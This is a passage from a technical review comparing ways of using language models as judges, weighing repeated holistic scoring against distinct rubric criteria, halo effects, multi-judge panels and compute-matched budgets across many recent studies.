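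For GPT-5.4, including the criterion raised accuracy by 3.0 points with a single call and by 2.1 points with eight calls, while repetition added 9.8 points. The gain at eight calls appeared in more than 99.9% of the researchers' resampled datasets. It was smaller for the Claude models, at 0.7 points for Sonnet and 1.0 for Haiku, and their accuracies have margins of error of nearly 2 points.

The paper's largest reported improvement, 13.5 points, is the difference between a single call to Sonnet (72.3%) and eight calls to Haiku with the criterion (85.8%). The two setups use different models, and the paper gives no single-call figure for Haiku that would show how much of the improvement came from changing the model. The criterion accounts for only 1.0 point, since Haiku reached 84.8% without it.

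The criterion did not make GPT-5.4 more consistent. The standard deviation of its scores for the same answer averaged 0.31 in one condition and 0.32 in the other. But ties at eight calls fell from 4.5% to 3.2%, so the criterion probably helped the judge separate answers it had been scoring alike. Averaging can't separate answers with the same long-run average score, which may be why the gains from averaging and from the criterion are mostly additive.

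The effect of a one-sentence criterion can depend heavily on the judge. On the 183 mathematics questions, the criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with eight calls from 74.9% to 79.2% but lowered Sonnet's from 89.0% to 75.3%. This drop isn't visible in the overall averages because Sonnet improved on factual accuracy, precise instructions and safety.

These figures may overstate what a criterion adds in ordinary use. The researchers chose each sentence using the benchmark's own category labels, so the sentence hints at what kind of flaw the wrong answers contain. They also didn't try an irrelevant sentence of the same length. (They did run a control with examples from other categories, but for a different technique.)

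### When repetition adds almost nothing

Frohn, of the education non-profit Khan Academy, used the same three GPT-5.4 models, also with reasoning off, and found no significant gain from repetition. The models scored 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning. Each call answered one yes-or-no criterion, and the majority verdict of three trained people served as the right answer. Taking a majority vote over seven calls instead of using one raised kappa by no more than 0.02 for any model.

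The repeated calls disagreed too rarely for voting to change much. Verdicts on the same item agreed with one another at a kappa between 0.89 and 0.97, and with the human verdicts at between 0.71 and 0.77. Most of the remaining errors were ones the judge made on every call.

Several differences from the RewardBench 2 experiment could explain the contrast. A yes-or-no verdict hides small changes in a judge's assessment that a score from 1 to 10 would show, and the students wrote only about 15 to 22 words per conversation on average. Frohn also combined verdicts by voting instead of averaging. An earlier study he cites, by Xue and colleagues, used voting too, and five votes on rubrics of two to four points improved agreement by less than 1%.

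Repeated holistic scoring is hard to interpret as a control, even when the number of calls is matched, because eight overall ratings may contain far more random variation than the answers to eight yes-or-no criteria. Averaging repeated answers may therefore improve the holistic score a lot but not improve the score on each criterion at all. Researchers can check this by repeating both kinds of question and reporting how much the answers vary.

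### What repetition cannot repair

GPT-5.4 has almost stopped improving on RewardBench 2 by the eighth call, which adds 0.1 points. With eight calls, it still fails on 18.5% of the questions.

Comparing models gives an idea of how much error remains after averaging. GPT-5.4 mini picks the same winner as the full model (itself averaged over eight calls) on 65.1% of questions with one call per answer, 75.0% with three, 77.5% with five and 78.7% with eight. Agreement levels off with the models still disagreeing on about a fifth of the questions, whereas it should keep rising towards 100% as both make more calls if per-call noise were the only difference between them. On each question where they disagree, at least one model has missed the right answer.

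Lail and Markham say that their data can't distinguish lasting differences in the two models' preferences from leftover noise. If the preferences do differ, more calls would only reinforce each model's choice. One could check directly by calling the full model sixteen times and comparing the first eight calls with the last eight. If the two halves agreed on 95% of questions, lasting differences between the models would explain most of the disagreement, whereas 80% agreement would point to noise.

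Changing the model can fix errors that remain after repeated scoring. On questions about following precise instructions, eight calls raised GPT-5.4's score from 34.0% to 44.7%, while Haiku scored 64.4% with the same prompt and number of calls.

Averaging different models also helps less when they share a bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures the gap between judges and people as an angle, where 0° is perfect alignment and 90° is none. Going from one judge to five reduced the angle by 7.6° to 9.5°, but on one rubric the five-judge average was still about 80° away from the human raters. The paper also shows that comparisons can mislead when they average different numbers of people. When the researchers compared the judges with the mean of three people, but each person with only one colleague, the five judges appeared to match the human consensus better than a person did on all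 three rubrics. Comparing both with the same two-person mean reversed that result on the more subjective rubrics.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, make a broader argument about methods such as repetition and voting. They distinguish a judge's stability, the share of harmless edits that leave its verdict unchanged, from its sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change the verdict. For example, rewording a scientific claim in a more formal style is harmless, but changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" makes the claim cover far more than the evidence supports, so a good judge should change its verdict.

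Seven judges were tested on edits that three people had independently labelled. With each judge's stability at 0.90 or more, stability averaged 0.945 and sensitivity averaged 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the meaningful changes. They noticed the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21% of the time.

A judge's stability sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on its sensitivity to real changes. For example, a judge that gives every claim the same verdict is perfectly stable but completely insensitive. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that voting and similar remedies can make a judge more stable without making it more sensitive.

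That prediction is still untested. The paper's results section and conclusion describe runs with repeated voting and with several judges combined, but an appendix lists both as not yet run. The proof shows only that higher stability doesn't guarantee higher sensitivity, so averaging may still improve sensitivity in practice.

Averaging repeated holistic grades could help when noise hides a real difference between two versions of a claim. Suppose overstating a claim lowers a judge's grade by 0.5 points on average, and the difference between two single grades has a noise standard deviation of 1.2. One grade for each version ranks the two correctly 66% of the time, and averaging eight grades for each version raises this to 88%. If overstating the claim doesn't change the judge's average grade, the figure stays at 50% however many grades the team averages.

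The seven judges probably include both cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, but it gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time, even at temperature 0. Averaging its grades might well reveal responses to meaningful changes that single grades obscure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 59% of the meaningful changes, and because it repeated its grade every time, asking it again under the same settings would not recover them.

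## Distinct criteria against repeats at the same number of calls

A different question might catch the changes that repeats of the same question miss. To test this, researchers can compare asking one holistic question m times with asking about m criteria once each. Both methods use m calls and produce m scores, so the number of scores can't explain a difference in accuracy.

If each criterion is about as hard to score as the whole answer, scoring distinct criteria can outperform repeating the holistic question, either because the criteria's errors are less correlated than the repeats' or because the criteria cover something the holistic question misses.

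Distinct criteria help most with flaws that a judge almost never catches when asked a general question. Suppose one physics answer is correct and another has a single flaw, a wrong unit conversion. If a judge asked "is this solution correct?" overlooks the flaw every time, eight repeats give both answers eight approvals. If the judge instead applies eight criteria and one covers units, the flawed answer gets only seven approvals and the correct answer wins, though one mistaken rejection of the correct answer would produce a tie. But if the judge catches the flaw on even a quarter of calls with the general question, the flawed answer loses two approvals on average over eight repeats, twice as many as with the criteria.

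### Different verifiers or one verifier repeated

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du ran an experiment close to this design in *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025). A language model wrote 16 candidate answers to each question. Judges, called aspect verifiers, approved or rejected each candidate, and the candidate with the most approvals won.

One version used a set of different verifiers, with eight on MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning) and seven on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The other version called the best single verifier from the set the same number of times. The table shows how often the winning candidate was correct.

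| Model that wrote the answers | MMLU-Pro, different | MMLU-Pro, repeated | GPQA, different | GPQA, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.7% | 66.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.3% | 71.0% | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.0% | 64.7% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.0% | 59% | 58% |

The different verifiers did better in seven of the eight comparisons, by an average of 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on GPQA. But repeating one verifier still gave most of the benefit of checking. On MMLU-Pro, it added 3.5 points over a single unchecked answer, while the different verifiers added 4.7.

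The differences are also small for tests of this size. An accuracy of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2.6 points for the 300 MMLU-Pro questions and 5 points for the 100 GPQA questions. The largest gap on MMLU-Pro is 2.3 points, or seven questions.

Both methods answered the same questions, so a paired test is more sensitive. It uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. The 8-point lead on GPQA would be significant at the 5% level only if there were no more than 12 such questions out of 100. The 6-point deficit would be significant only if there were exactly six, all favoring the repeated verifier. Winning seven comparisons out of eight is not significant at the 5% level, because a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided 7% of the time. The comparisons also aren't independent, because they share questions and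 verifiers.

Besides having distinct criteria, the different verifiers had the advantage of running on two models, while the repeated verifier always used the same one. Six of the eight MMLU-Pro verifiers used GPT-4o mini and two used Gemini 1.5 Flash. For GPQA, four used GPT-4o mini and three used Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Mixing models could account for the whole difference. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had language models check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "color: silver". Three models from different families, all using the same prompt, reached 91.8% accuracy, while one family with three different prompts reached 89.9%. That 1.9-point gap involves no new criteria and is larger than the average advantage on either of Lifshitz and colleagues' tests, though the task is quite different.

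Many of the verifiers don't differ in their criteria. Five of the eight used on MMLU-Pro check general correctness in different ways, such as looking for common mistakes or testing edge cases.

Lifshitz and colleagues also ran sets in which every verifier used the same model that had written the answers, which removes the mixing of models. On MMLU-Pro, the single-model set scored lower than the repeated verifier for Gemini 1.5 Flash (64.0% against 66.3%) but higher for GPT-4o mini (65.7% against 64.7%). On GPQA, it scored higher for both Gemini 1.5 Flash (43% against 39%) and GPT-4o mini (46% against 42%). These comparisons are loose, since the sets may differ in size from the original ones and the repeated verifier may have run on the other model.

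The researchers started with 20 verifiers and kept the subset that did best on about 100 labelled validation questions per test. The results above come from separate questions, so this selection does not inflate them, but they are for criteria tuned on labelled data, which a team writing its own rubric may not have.

All 20 verifiers together, with no selection, did no better than the repeated verifier, which had the advantage of being the best of its set. Averaged over the four models, the 20 verifiers scored 0.1 points lower on MMLU-Pro and the same on GPQA, even though they used 20 calls per candidate instead of eight or seven.

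### Hundreds of calls against one

*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) tested a method that uses far more criteria. The judge first compares 1,985 pairs of RewardBench answers holistically. It then writes sub-questions based on the pairs it got wrong, each in the form "if this condition applies, which response better meets this requirement?" The method sorts these questions into 25 groups. For a new pair, the judge picks the relevant groups and answers several questions from each, and the response with more votes wins.

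The researchers tested SESSE on another 1,000 pairs against a baseline of one holistic call, in which the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. Their published comparison leaves out pairs on which SESSE's votes tied. The last two columns below include those pairs, with each tie counted as half right, the expected result of a coin flip.

| Judge | One holistic call | SESSE | SESSE ties | One holistic call, all pairs | SESSE, all pairs |
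|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% | 69.1% | 62.8% |

SESSE did worse than holistic judging with all three judge models, though the gap was significant only for the two weaker ones, not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Leaving out pairs that SESSE scores as ties makes it look better, because the holistic judge has to choose on those pairs and gets 67% to 70% of them right. Including them widens the gap for Qwen from 3.5 to 6.3 points.

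SESSE needs about 282 calls per pair with ten questions per group, but the 93.3% comes from a version with two. One question per group gave 92.3% and ten gave 93.0%, so most of the extra calls did not improve the result.

Qwen's accuracy peaked at three questions per group and was 2 points lower at ten. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to redundancy, since a single condition covered 51.9% of the pairs and further questions mostly repeated it. Questions written by a stronger model did not raise Qwen's peak.

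The experiment didn't test repeated holistic calls, so it can't show how scoring by criteria compares with the same number of holistic calls. Scoring by criteria would probably have lost that comparison, because it was less accurate than a single holistic call, and repeating a holistic question rarely lowers accuracy.

Accuracy on some kinds of questions changed much more than overall accuracy did. On prompts that a model should refuse, SESSE raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, accuracy fell by 27% in relative terms, because the judge applied safety criteria where they didn't belong. The criteria made the judge detect something it had been missing, but seem to have done so partly by making it favor refusals in general.

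Lee and colleagues recommend SESSE mainly for its record of votes, which can help people find mislabelled pairs and see where a judge goes wrong. That benefit may justify the computation SESSE needs, but it is separate from higher accuracy.

### Why many criteria can act as few

Criteria with different names can lead a judge to the same observation. In an example from Lifshitz and colleagues, five verifiers, all running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, checked a wrong solution to a counting problem. The solution considered only numbers ending in 0. The verifier that checked factual correctness and the one that explained the solution in a different way both rejected it for leaving out numbers such as 131 and 132. If the model had not noticed the omission, both would probably have approved the solution.

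Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this kind of overlap in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared each answer with one from a baseline model, rating correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style and giving an overall verdict in the same reply. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. The researchers use the term "factor collapse" for supposedly separate criteria behaving almost interchangeably.

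The 0.93 is a correlation between scores, but the effective-number formula takes the correlation between errors, so 0.93 can't be used to conclude that five criteria are worth 1.06 independent scores. The answers in this test came from models ranging from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Even a judge that scored every criterion perfectly would give correlated scores, because the stronger models' answers were usually more correct, more complete and better written.

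The wording of the rubric probably contributed as well, because judges were told that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

Scoring all the criteria in one reply could also have linked them. Feuer and colleagues tested this by having judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that joint scoring did not cause the problem. A stable ranking is rather weak evidence, however, because the strongest models could stay on top whether or not the criteria became more distinct.

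DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores explained very little of its overall verdicts, and only 29% when it reasoned first. This doesn't fit the idea that a single impression determines all five criterion scores, because that impression should determine the overall verdict too. So even when criterion scores are highly correlated with each other, they may not predict the overall verdict.

### Separating halo from real quality

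To find out how much of the correlation comes from the judge, researchers have to remove the part that comes from the answers. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-scoring study described earlier, does this with a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's general level, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. For a strong essay, the model predicts high marks on both grammar and argument. If a judge marks an essay higher than predicted on both, the leftover correlation suggests halo.

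Across the twelve judges, the correlations between criteria range from 0.15 to 0.49 with the adjustment and from 0.48 to 0.79 without it.

The remaining correlation may understate the shared error. The model estimates an essay's level from the whole panel's scores, so if all twelve judges overrated long essays, it would estimate a higher level for those essays and the error would not appear in the residuals.

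People show halo too. The study's original comparison suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained human raters, but the two groups had scored different essays with different rubrics. A later check compared them on the same two sets of essays.

| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
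| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. The study leaves the question unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. Halo estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people. Any effective number calculated from such correlations is therefore a rough guide.

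Asking about each criterion in a separate call reduced halo. Across six of the cheaper judges, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. If errors are correlated this strongly, five criteria are worth 2.2 independent scores in a joint call and 3.0 in separate calls. With the gap and single-score variance from the earlier worked example, switching to separate calls would raise accuracy from 71.1% to 74.2%.

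Rao and Callison-Burch's direct comparison of joint and separate calls found no such gain. Halo may have been weaker on their mostly factual checks, or the judge may have made the errors that mattered whether or not it saw the other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) sets the standard that a joint call's verdict on a criterion should stay the same whichever other criteria appear beside it, though a judge that meets this standard can still be wrong.

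Overlapping criteria also give extra weight to the quality they share, as splitting a criterion into several does. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes removing redundant criteria and giving less weight to highly correlated ones.

However, removing every correlated criterion would go too far. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, five criteria overlapped so much that they behaved like two or three, yet each still contributed to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work. Two criteria can agree on nearly every report and still disagree on an unusual one, for example a report with polished formatting and invented data.

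### What panels of models can tell us about criteria

The clearest measurements of overlapping errors come from panels in which several models answer the same question. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

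The panel reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates at each level of difficulty but made their errors independently. The best single judge reached 71.8%, and on three other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This doesn't mean that a model picked at random is as good as a panel, because a team needs labelled data to identify the best judge.

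In any set of scores, including criteria scored by one model, the last few scores add little, as the effective-number formula predicts. For example, five judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent ones.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. An answer that passes all eight criteria on a rubric deserves similar caution if the same misunderstanding could have affected every verdict.

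Adding a weak judge can also lower a panel's accuracy. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised accuracy. A poor criterion could likewise lower a rubric's accuracy, as the extra questions did for Qwen in SESSE.

The figure of 2.18 itself does not apply to criteria. Judges on a panel answer the same question, so when two disagree, at least one is wrong. Scores on two criteria can differ and both be correct, because an answer can be clear but false. Low correlation between criterion scores therefore does not prove that their errors are independent.

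One model's errors on eight criteria could overlap more than nine models' errors on one question, because the same gaps in knowledge affect every verdict. Scarinci and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their full panel of 21 judges combined seven model families with three prompts, but was worth only about 2.6 independent judges. Accuracy varied more between families than between prompts. But their prompts were different versions of the same question, so the study didn't test questions about different qualities.

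Errors could also overlap less across distinct criteria than across panels of different models, because much of the overlap on panels seems to come from the question itself. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, models from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for models from different families. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction". If models from different companies misread the same sentences in the same way, changing the question might prevent shared errors that changing the model does not.

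The paper reran the whole panel with new wording, with the answer options in reverse order and at a higher temperature, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, so having a judge write a rationale for each criterion may not make its errors more independent. However, these tests changed the prompt for every judge at once, so they don't measure how closely a model's errors on one prompt match its errors on another.

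Measuring error correlation for a rubric requires human labels for each criterion as well as for the answer as a whole. Researchers could then compare the error correlation between two criteria with that between two repeats of the holistic question. If the two were about the same, any advantage of the rubric over repeats would have to come from the content of the criteria.

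## Extra inference tokens and compute-matched holistic judging

A rubric judge and a holistic judge can make the same number of calls and still use very different amounts of computation. If each criterion call produces a paragraph of reasoning and each holistic call produces only a score, the rubric judge might be more accurate simply because it reasoned for longer.

### More samples or longer reasoning

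A team can use extra computation to collect and average more scores from a judge, or to let the judge reason for longer before giving each score.

Averaging more scores reduces only the noise that varies from call to call, while longer reasoning can also reduce errors that the calls share. For example, a judge that overlooks the same sign error every time it skims a solution might find it in one call by working through the algebra line by line.

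In the error model's worked example, averaging eight quick scores raised accuracy from 64.5% to 75.2%. If longer reasoning halved both the shared error and the noise, a single score would reach 77.2%, and the maximum accuracy from averaging unlimited scores would rise from 79.8% to 95.2%. If longer reasoning reduced only the noise, it would have the same effect as averaging. Frohn's results for GPT-5.4 look more like a reduction in both, since a low reasoning setting improved agreement with human raters more than a vote over seven calls did.

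Writing more before scoring can help a judge whatever the criteria are, because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The judge can work out an intermediate result, such as the correct answer, and use it in the next step, rather than having to do all its checking before the first token.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman also tested whether extra tokens help when they carry no information. They trained small models on artificial number puzzles. With a row of dots before the answer, the models could solve some puzzles that they could not solve when answering immediately, but they needed specially designed training to learn to use the dots.

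Later models show some benefit without such training. *Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens or Problem Repeats to Improve (No-CoT) Math Performance* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that adding filler text before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics problems from 45% to 51% when the model answered without writing any reasoning. These experiments tested problem-solving, so the effect on judges is uncertain, but a long rubric might help a judge slightly just by giving it more text to process.

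### What counts as the same budget

"Compute-matched" can refer to at least five budgets:

- **Calls** are the number of requests to the judge.
- **Output tokens** are everything the judge writes, including reasoning that the provider hides from the user.
- **Total tokens** also include everything the judge reads.
- **Money** is the bill, which depends on prices and discounts.
- **Reasoning effort** is a setting, such as "medium" or "high", that controls roughly how much a model reasons.

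The choice of budget can decide the result. Suppose a rubric judge makes eight criterion calls, each with 1,000 input tokens and 60 output tokens. A holistic call also has 1,000 input tokens but needs 160 output tokens to cover the whole answer. Input costs $1 per million tokens and output costs $5. The table shows how many complete holistic calls fit in each budget and the accuracy that the error model predicts for them.

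| Budget matched | Rubric judge uses | Holistic calls that fit | Predicted holistic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 8 | 8 | 75.2% |
| Output tokens | 480 | 3 | 70.7% |
| Total tokens | 8,480 | 7 | 74.7% |
| Money | 1.04 cents | 5 | 73.3% |

A rubric with 74% accuracy would beat the holistic judge if the researchers matched the two on output tokens or money, but lose if they matched them on calls or total tokens. If the provider charged for the holistic prompt only once, as in Lail and Markham's experiment, the same money would buy 11 holistic scores, with a predicted accuracy of 76.2%.

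A study that counts only visible explanations can miss most of a judge's output tokens, because the judge also produces hidden reasoning. In Rao and Callison-Burch's separate-call runs, hidden reasoning made up 58% of output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, 90% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Monetary cost depends on billing details that have little to do with judging. Luna's provider gave a discount on repeated prompt text, which covered about 80% of the prompt tokens in the separate calls. Without the discount, separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as joint ones, instead of 1.82 times. Each request put the criterion before the answer, so the discount covered little more than the fixed instructions. Putting the answer first might have made the separate calls even cheaper.

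Reasoning effort is the least precise way to set a computation budget. Compared with the default setting, "high" increased Gemini's output by 180%, Luna's by 45% and DeepSeek's by 16%. Because two judges on the same setting can use very different amounts of computation, researchers need to report token counts as well.

### Making a holistic judge use its budget

The simplest way to use up a compute budget is to make more holistic calls, but that only tests the effect of more samples. To test the effect of longer reasoning, researchers can raise the judge's effort setting, or tell it to solve the task first, compare its solution with the answer and reconsider its first impression before scoring.

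These instructions have to stay general. If the prompt lists accuracy, completeness and clarity to check in that order, the holistic judge has a rubric too, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the criteria.

A forced minimum length is less reliable. A judge whose score is already settled at 7 can reach 500 words by restating its reasons, which doesn't affect the score. A maximum length doesn't help either, because the judge can stop well before reaching it.

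Researchers can check whether the extra tokens in longer judgments are padding by comparing those judgments with a simple rerun. Rao and Callison-Burch collected the data for this comparison on 529 verdicts. Luna's high-effort run increased the median output per answer by 39% but changed verdicts no more often than a rerun at the default setting. The high-effort run matched 83.7% of the original verdicts and the rerun matched 83.6%. For Gemini, the high-effort run matched 94.0% and the rerun matched 97.0%, so the extra reasoning did change some verdicts.

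A changed verdict can still be wrong, so researchers should also measure accuracy at several reasoning lengths. If accuracy rises and then levels off, the holistic judge has probably gained most of the benefit of longer reasoning. If accuracy is flat from the start, either the judge can't make use of the extra tokens or its remaining errors don't come from a lack of reasoning.

### The same criteria, asked in different ways

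Some studies keep the criteria fixed and change only how the judge receives them, so any difference in accuracy comes from something other than the criteria.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria for whether a response followed its instructions. The judges received either the whole checklist in one call or one criterion per call, and gave their verdicts either immediately or after writing their reasoning. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on criteria the response met and the accuracy on criteria it didn't, so guessing gives 50%.

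| Judge | Whole checklist, no reasoning | Whole checklist, reasoning | One criterion per call, no reasoning | One criterion per call, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Separate calls added 7 to 12 points, and reasoning added 7 to 9. The study did not match token counts, and separate calls with reasoning probably used by far the most tokens.

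The way the benchmark was built also favours separate calls. Four judges first scored all the criteria on a checklist in a single call, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The judges then scored these criteria again one at a time, giving reasons. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the official label for the "easy" part of the benchmark.

GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges, so its 95.7% on the easy part, with separate calls and reasoning, largely measures how often it repeats its own earlier verdicts. Its whole-checklist score was 79.7%.

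The "hard" part is somewhat fairer because the four judges had also disagreed in separate calls. Two other models chose the labels for this part after reading the judges' reasons. With reasoning, the advantage of separate calls shrinks from 16.0 points on the easy part to 4.2 on the hard part for GPT-4.1, and from 10.8 to 5.2 for Qwen.

Reasoning matters more than separate calls on these hard criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 59.0% when judging whole checklists with reasoning and 56.0% when judging criteria separately without it. Qwen scored 57.6% and 51.0% in the same two conditions. If only the separate calls were allowed to reason, part of their gain over the joint call would come from reasoning rather than separation.

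Rao and Callison-Burch found almost no advantage in using separate calls. They did not choose criteria based on disagreement in joint calls, and all their judges had built-in reasoning, which Pan and colleagues' two judges lacked. A model that can reason before answering may not need a separate call to give each criterion enough attention.

Switching from separate calls to joint ones changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 22.6% of DeepSeek's and 11.6% of Gemini's. Rerunning joint requests changed fewer verdicts for every judge, so noise explains only part of the difference. The runs took place eight days apart, so model updates could also have contributed. But about as many verdicts became wrong as became right.

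*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports a similar shift with less noise. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in joint and separate calls on 88.7% of medical criteria. Repeated runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time, so switching between joint and separate calls caused most of the changes. Only 36% of answers kept the same verdict on every criterion. The paper uses the separate verdicts as its reference and does not compare the changes with human labels, so it does not show which set-up is more accurate.

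### Judging one part of the answer at a time

Researchers can also split up the text instead of the question. Wang, He and colleagues (*Time to REFLECT*, 2026) took work by AI research agents and planted a single flaw, such as an invented citation, in a copy of each piece. A judge saw either the whole piece or one small part at a time. It scored the original and the copy, and was counted as correct only if the original scored higher. These are the results when the judge scored several dimensions and averaged them.

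| Judge | Agent's reasoning, whole | Agent's reasoning, by step | Final report, whole | Final report, by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Scoring by part also did better in all eight comparisons that used one overall score instead of several dimensions, by 2.8 to 34.3 points.

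The low figures suggest that the judges often gave tied scores. A judge that picked at random and never tied would get about 50%, so Qwen3-32B's score of zero almost certainly means it gave both versions the same score nearly every time. One flaw in a long text may be too small to change the text's score on a 1-to-5 scale, but it can easily change the score of the paragraph it appears in. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from breaking ties.

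The two set-ups also used different criteria for the agents' reasoning. The whole-text judge rated coherence, factual accuracy, information density and synthesis, while the step-by-step judge rated relevance, quality and contribution. The comparison therefore changes both the criteria and the amount of text.

The study did not match tokens either, and step-by-step judging can use many more of them because the study's prompt includes all the previous steps each time the judge rates a new one. Scoring every step of a 20-step trace this way, with 500 tokens per step, would require the judge to read 105,000 trace tokens, compared with 10,000 for a single holistic call. A holistic judge with the same input budget could read the whole trace ten times.

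Scoring by part was worse for some flaws. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at detecting shallow reflection and drift away from the topic when they saw the whole text, because those flaws may not be visible in any single passage. *Time to REFLECT* also reports that more expensive set-ups were usually more accurate.

### When more reasoning helps

Rao and Callison-Burch raised the effort setting of their separate-call judges while keeping the criteria and the number of calls fixed. No judge's overall accuracy across the nine sets of answers changed by more than 0.5 points. Only one of 27 comparisons stayed significant after correction, a 2.5-point gain for Gemini on learner essays.

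High effort didn't correct the mistakes that the judges shared. One test used 84 of the most confident errors on graded criteria made by Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. The language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts at default effort and 97.2% at high effort. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the share would have been about half. Human raters had disagreed on many of these cases, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible judgments.

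Jev shows that a judge doesn't always need to write anything. Its accuracy differed significantly from the separate-call judges' in 8 of 27 comparisons, and it was more accurate in 4 of those 8. But Jev is a different model, built for this kind of task, and none of the other judges ran with reasoning switched off, so the result doesn't show that they would be as accurate without reasoning.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges at low, medium and high effort, using answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. With the full rubric, which included the official answer where one existed, higher effort changed a judge's average mark by at most 0.006 of full marks. When Luna wrote the answers instead of grading them, higher effort raised its marks by 0.143.

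Higher effort made the judges' individual marks more consistent, a change that a stable average can hide. When Luna regraded the same answer, the standard deviation of its marks was 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. The variance fell by a factor of 4.4, so one high-effort grade was about as consistent as the average of four or five low-effort grades. Sonnet's variance fell by a factor of 2.1. In this case, longer reasoning mainly had the same effect as averaging repeated grades.

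Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Reliability here is the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 |
| Official answer, without the criteria and score levels | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference as long as the judge had the official answer. When the judge had neither, marks rose by an average of 0.074 of full marks, and the level of effort then made a difference. Luna's marks differed from the average of the full-rubric judges by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

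This is probably because a judge without the official answer has to work out the solution itself. The judges separated good answers from bad as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question whose answers they could derive. But the spread of their marks fell to about a third of its original size on questions they could check only against the official answer.

A rubric can therefore reduce the need for reasoning by supplying information. If the rubric reveals the answer and the holistic prompt doesn't, extra tokens may help the holistic judge on questions it can solve, but they can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

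Lin's evidence is limited because no human graded the answers, so the study measures agreement between judges rather than accuracy. Three of the 12 questions also had no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judge with only the question and the answer it was grading.

### How the budget is spent

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) tested larger budgets, measured in dollars and spent on repeated scoring. Two models each wrote 128 solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, then scored their own solutions to pick the best.

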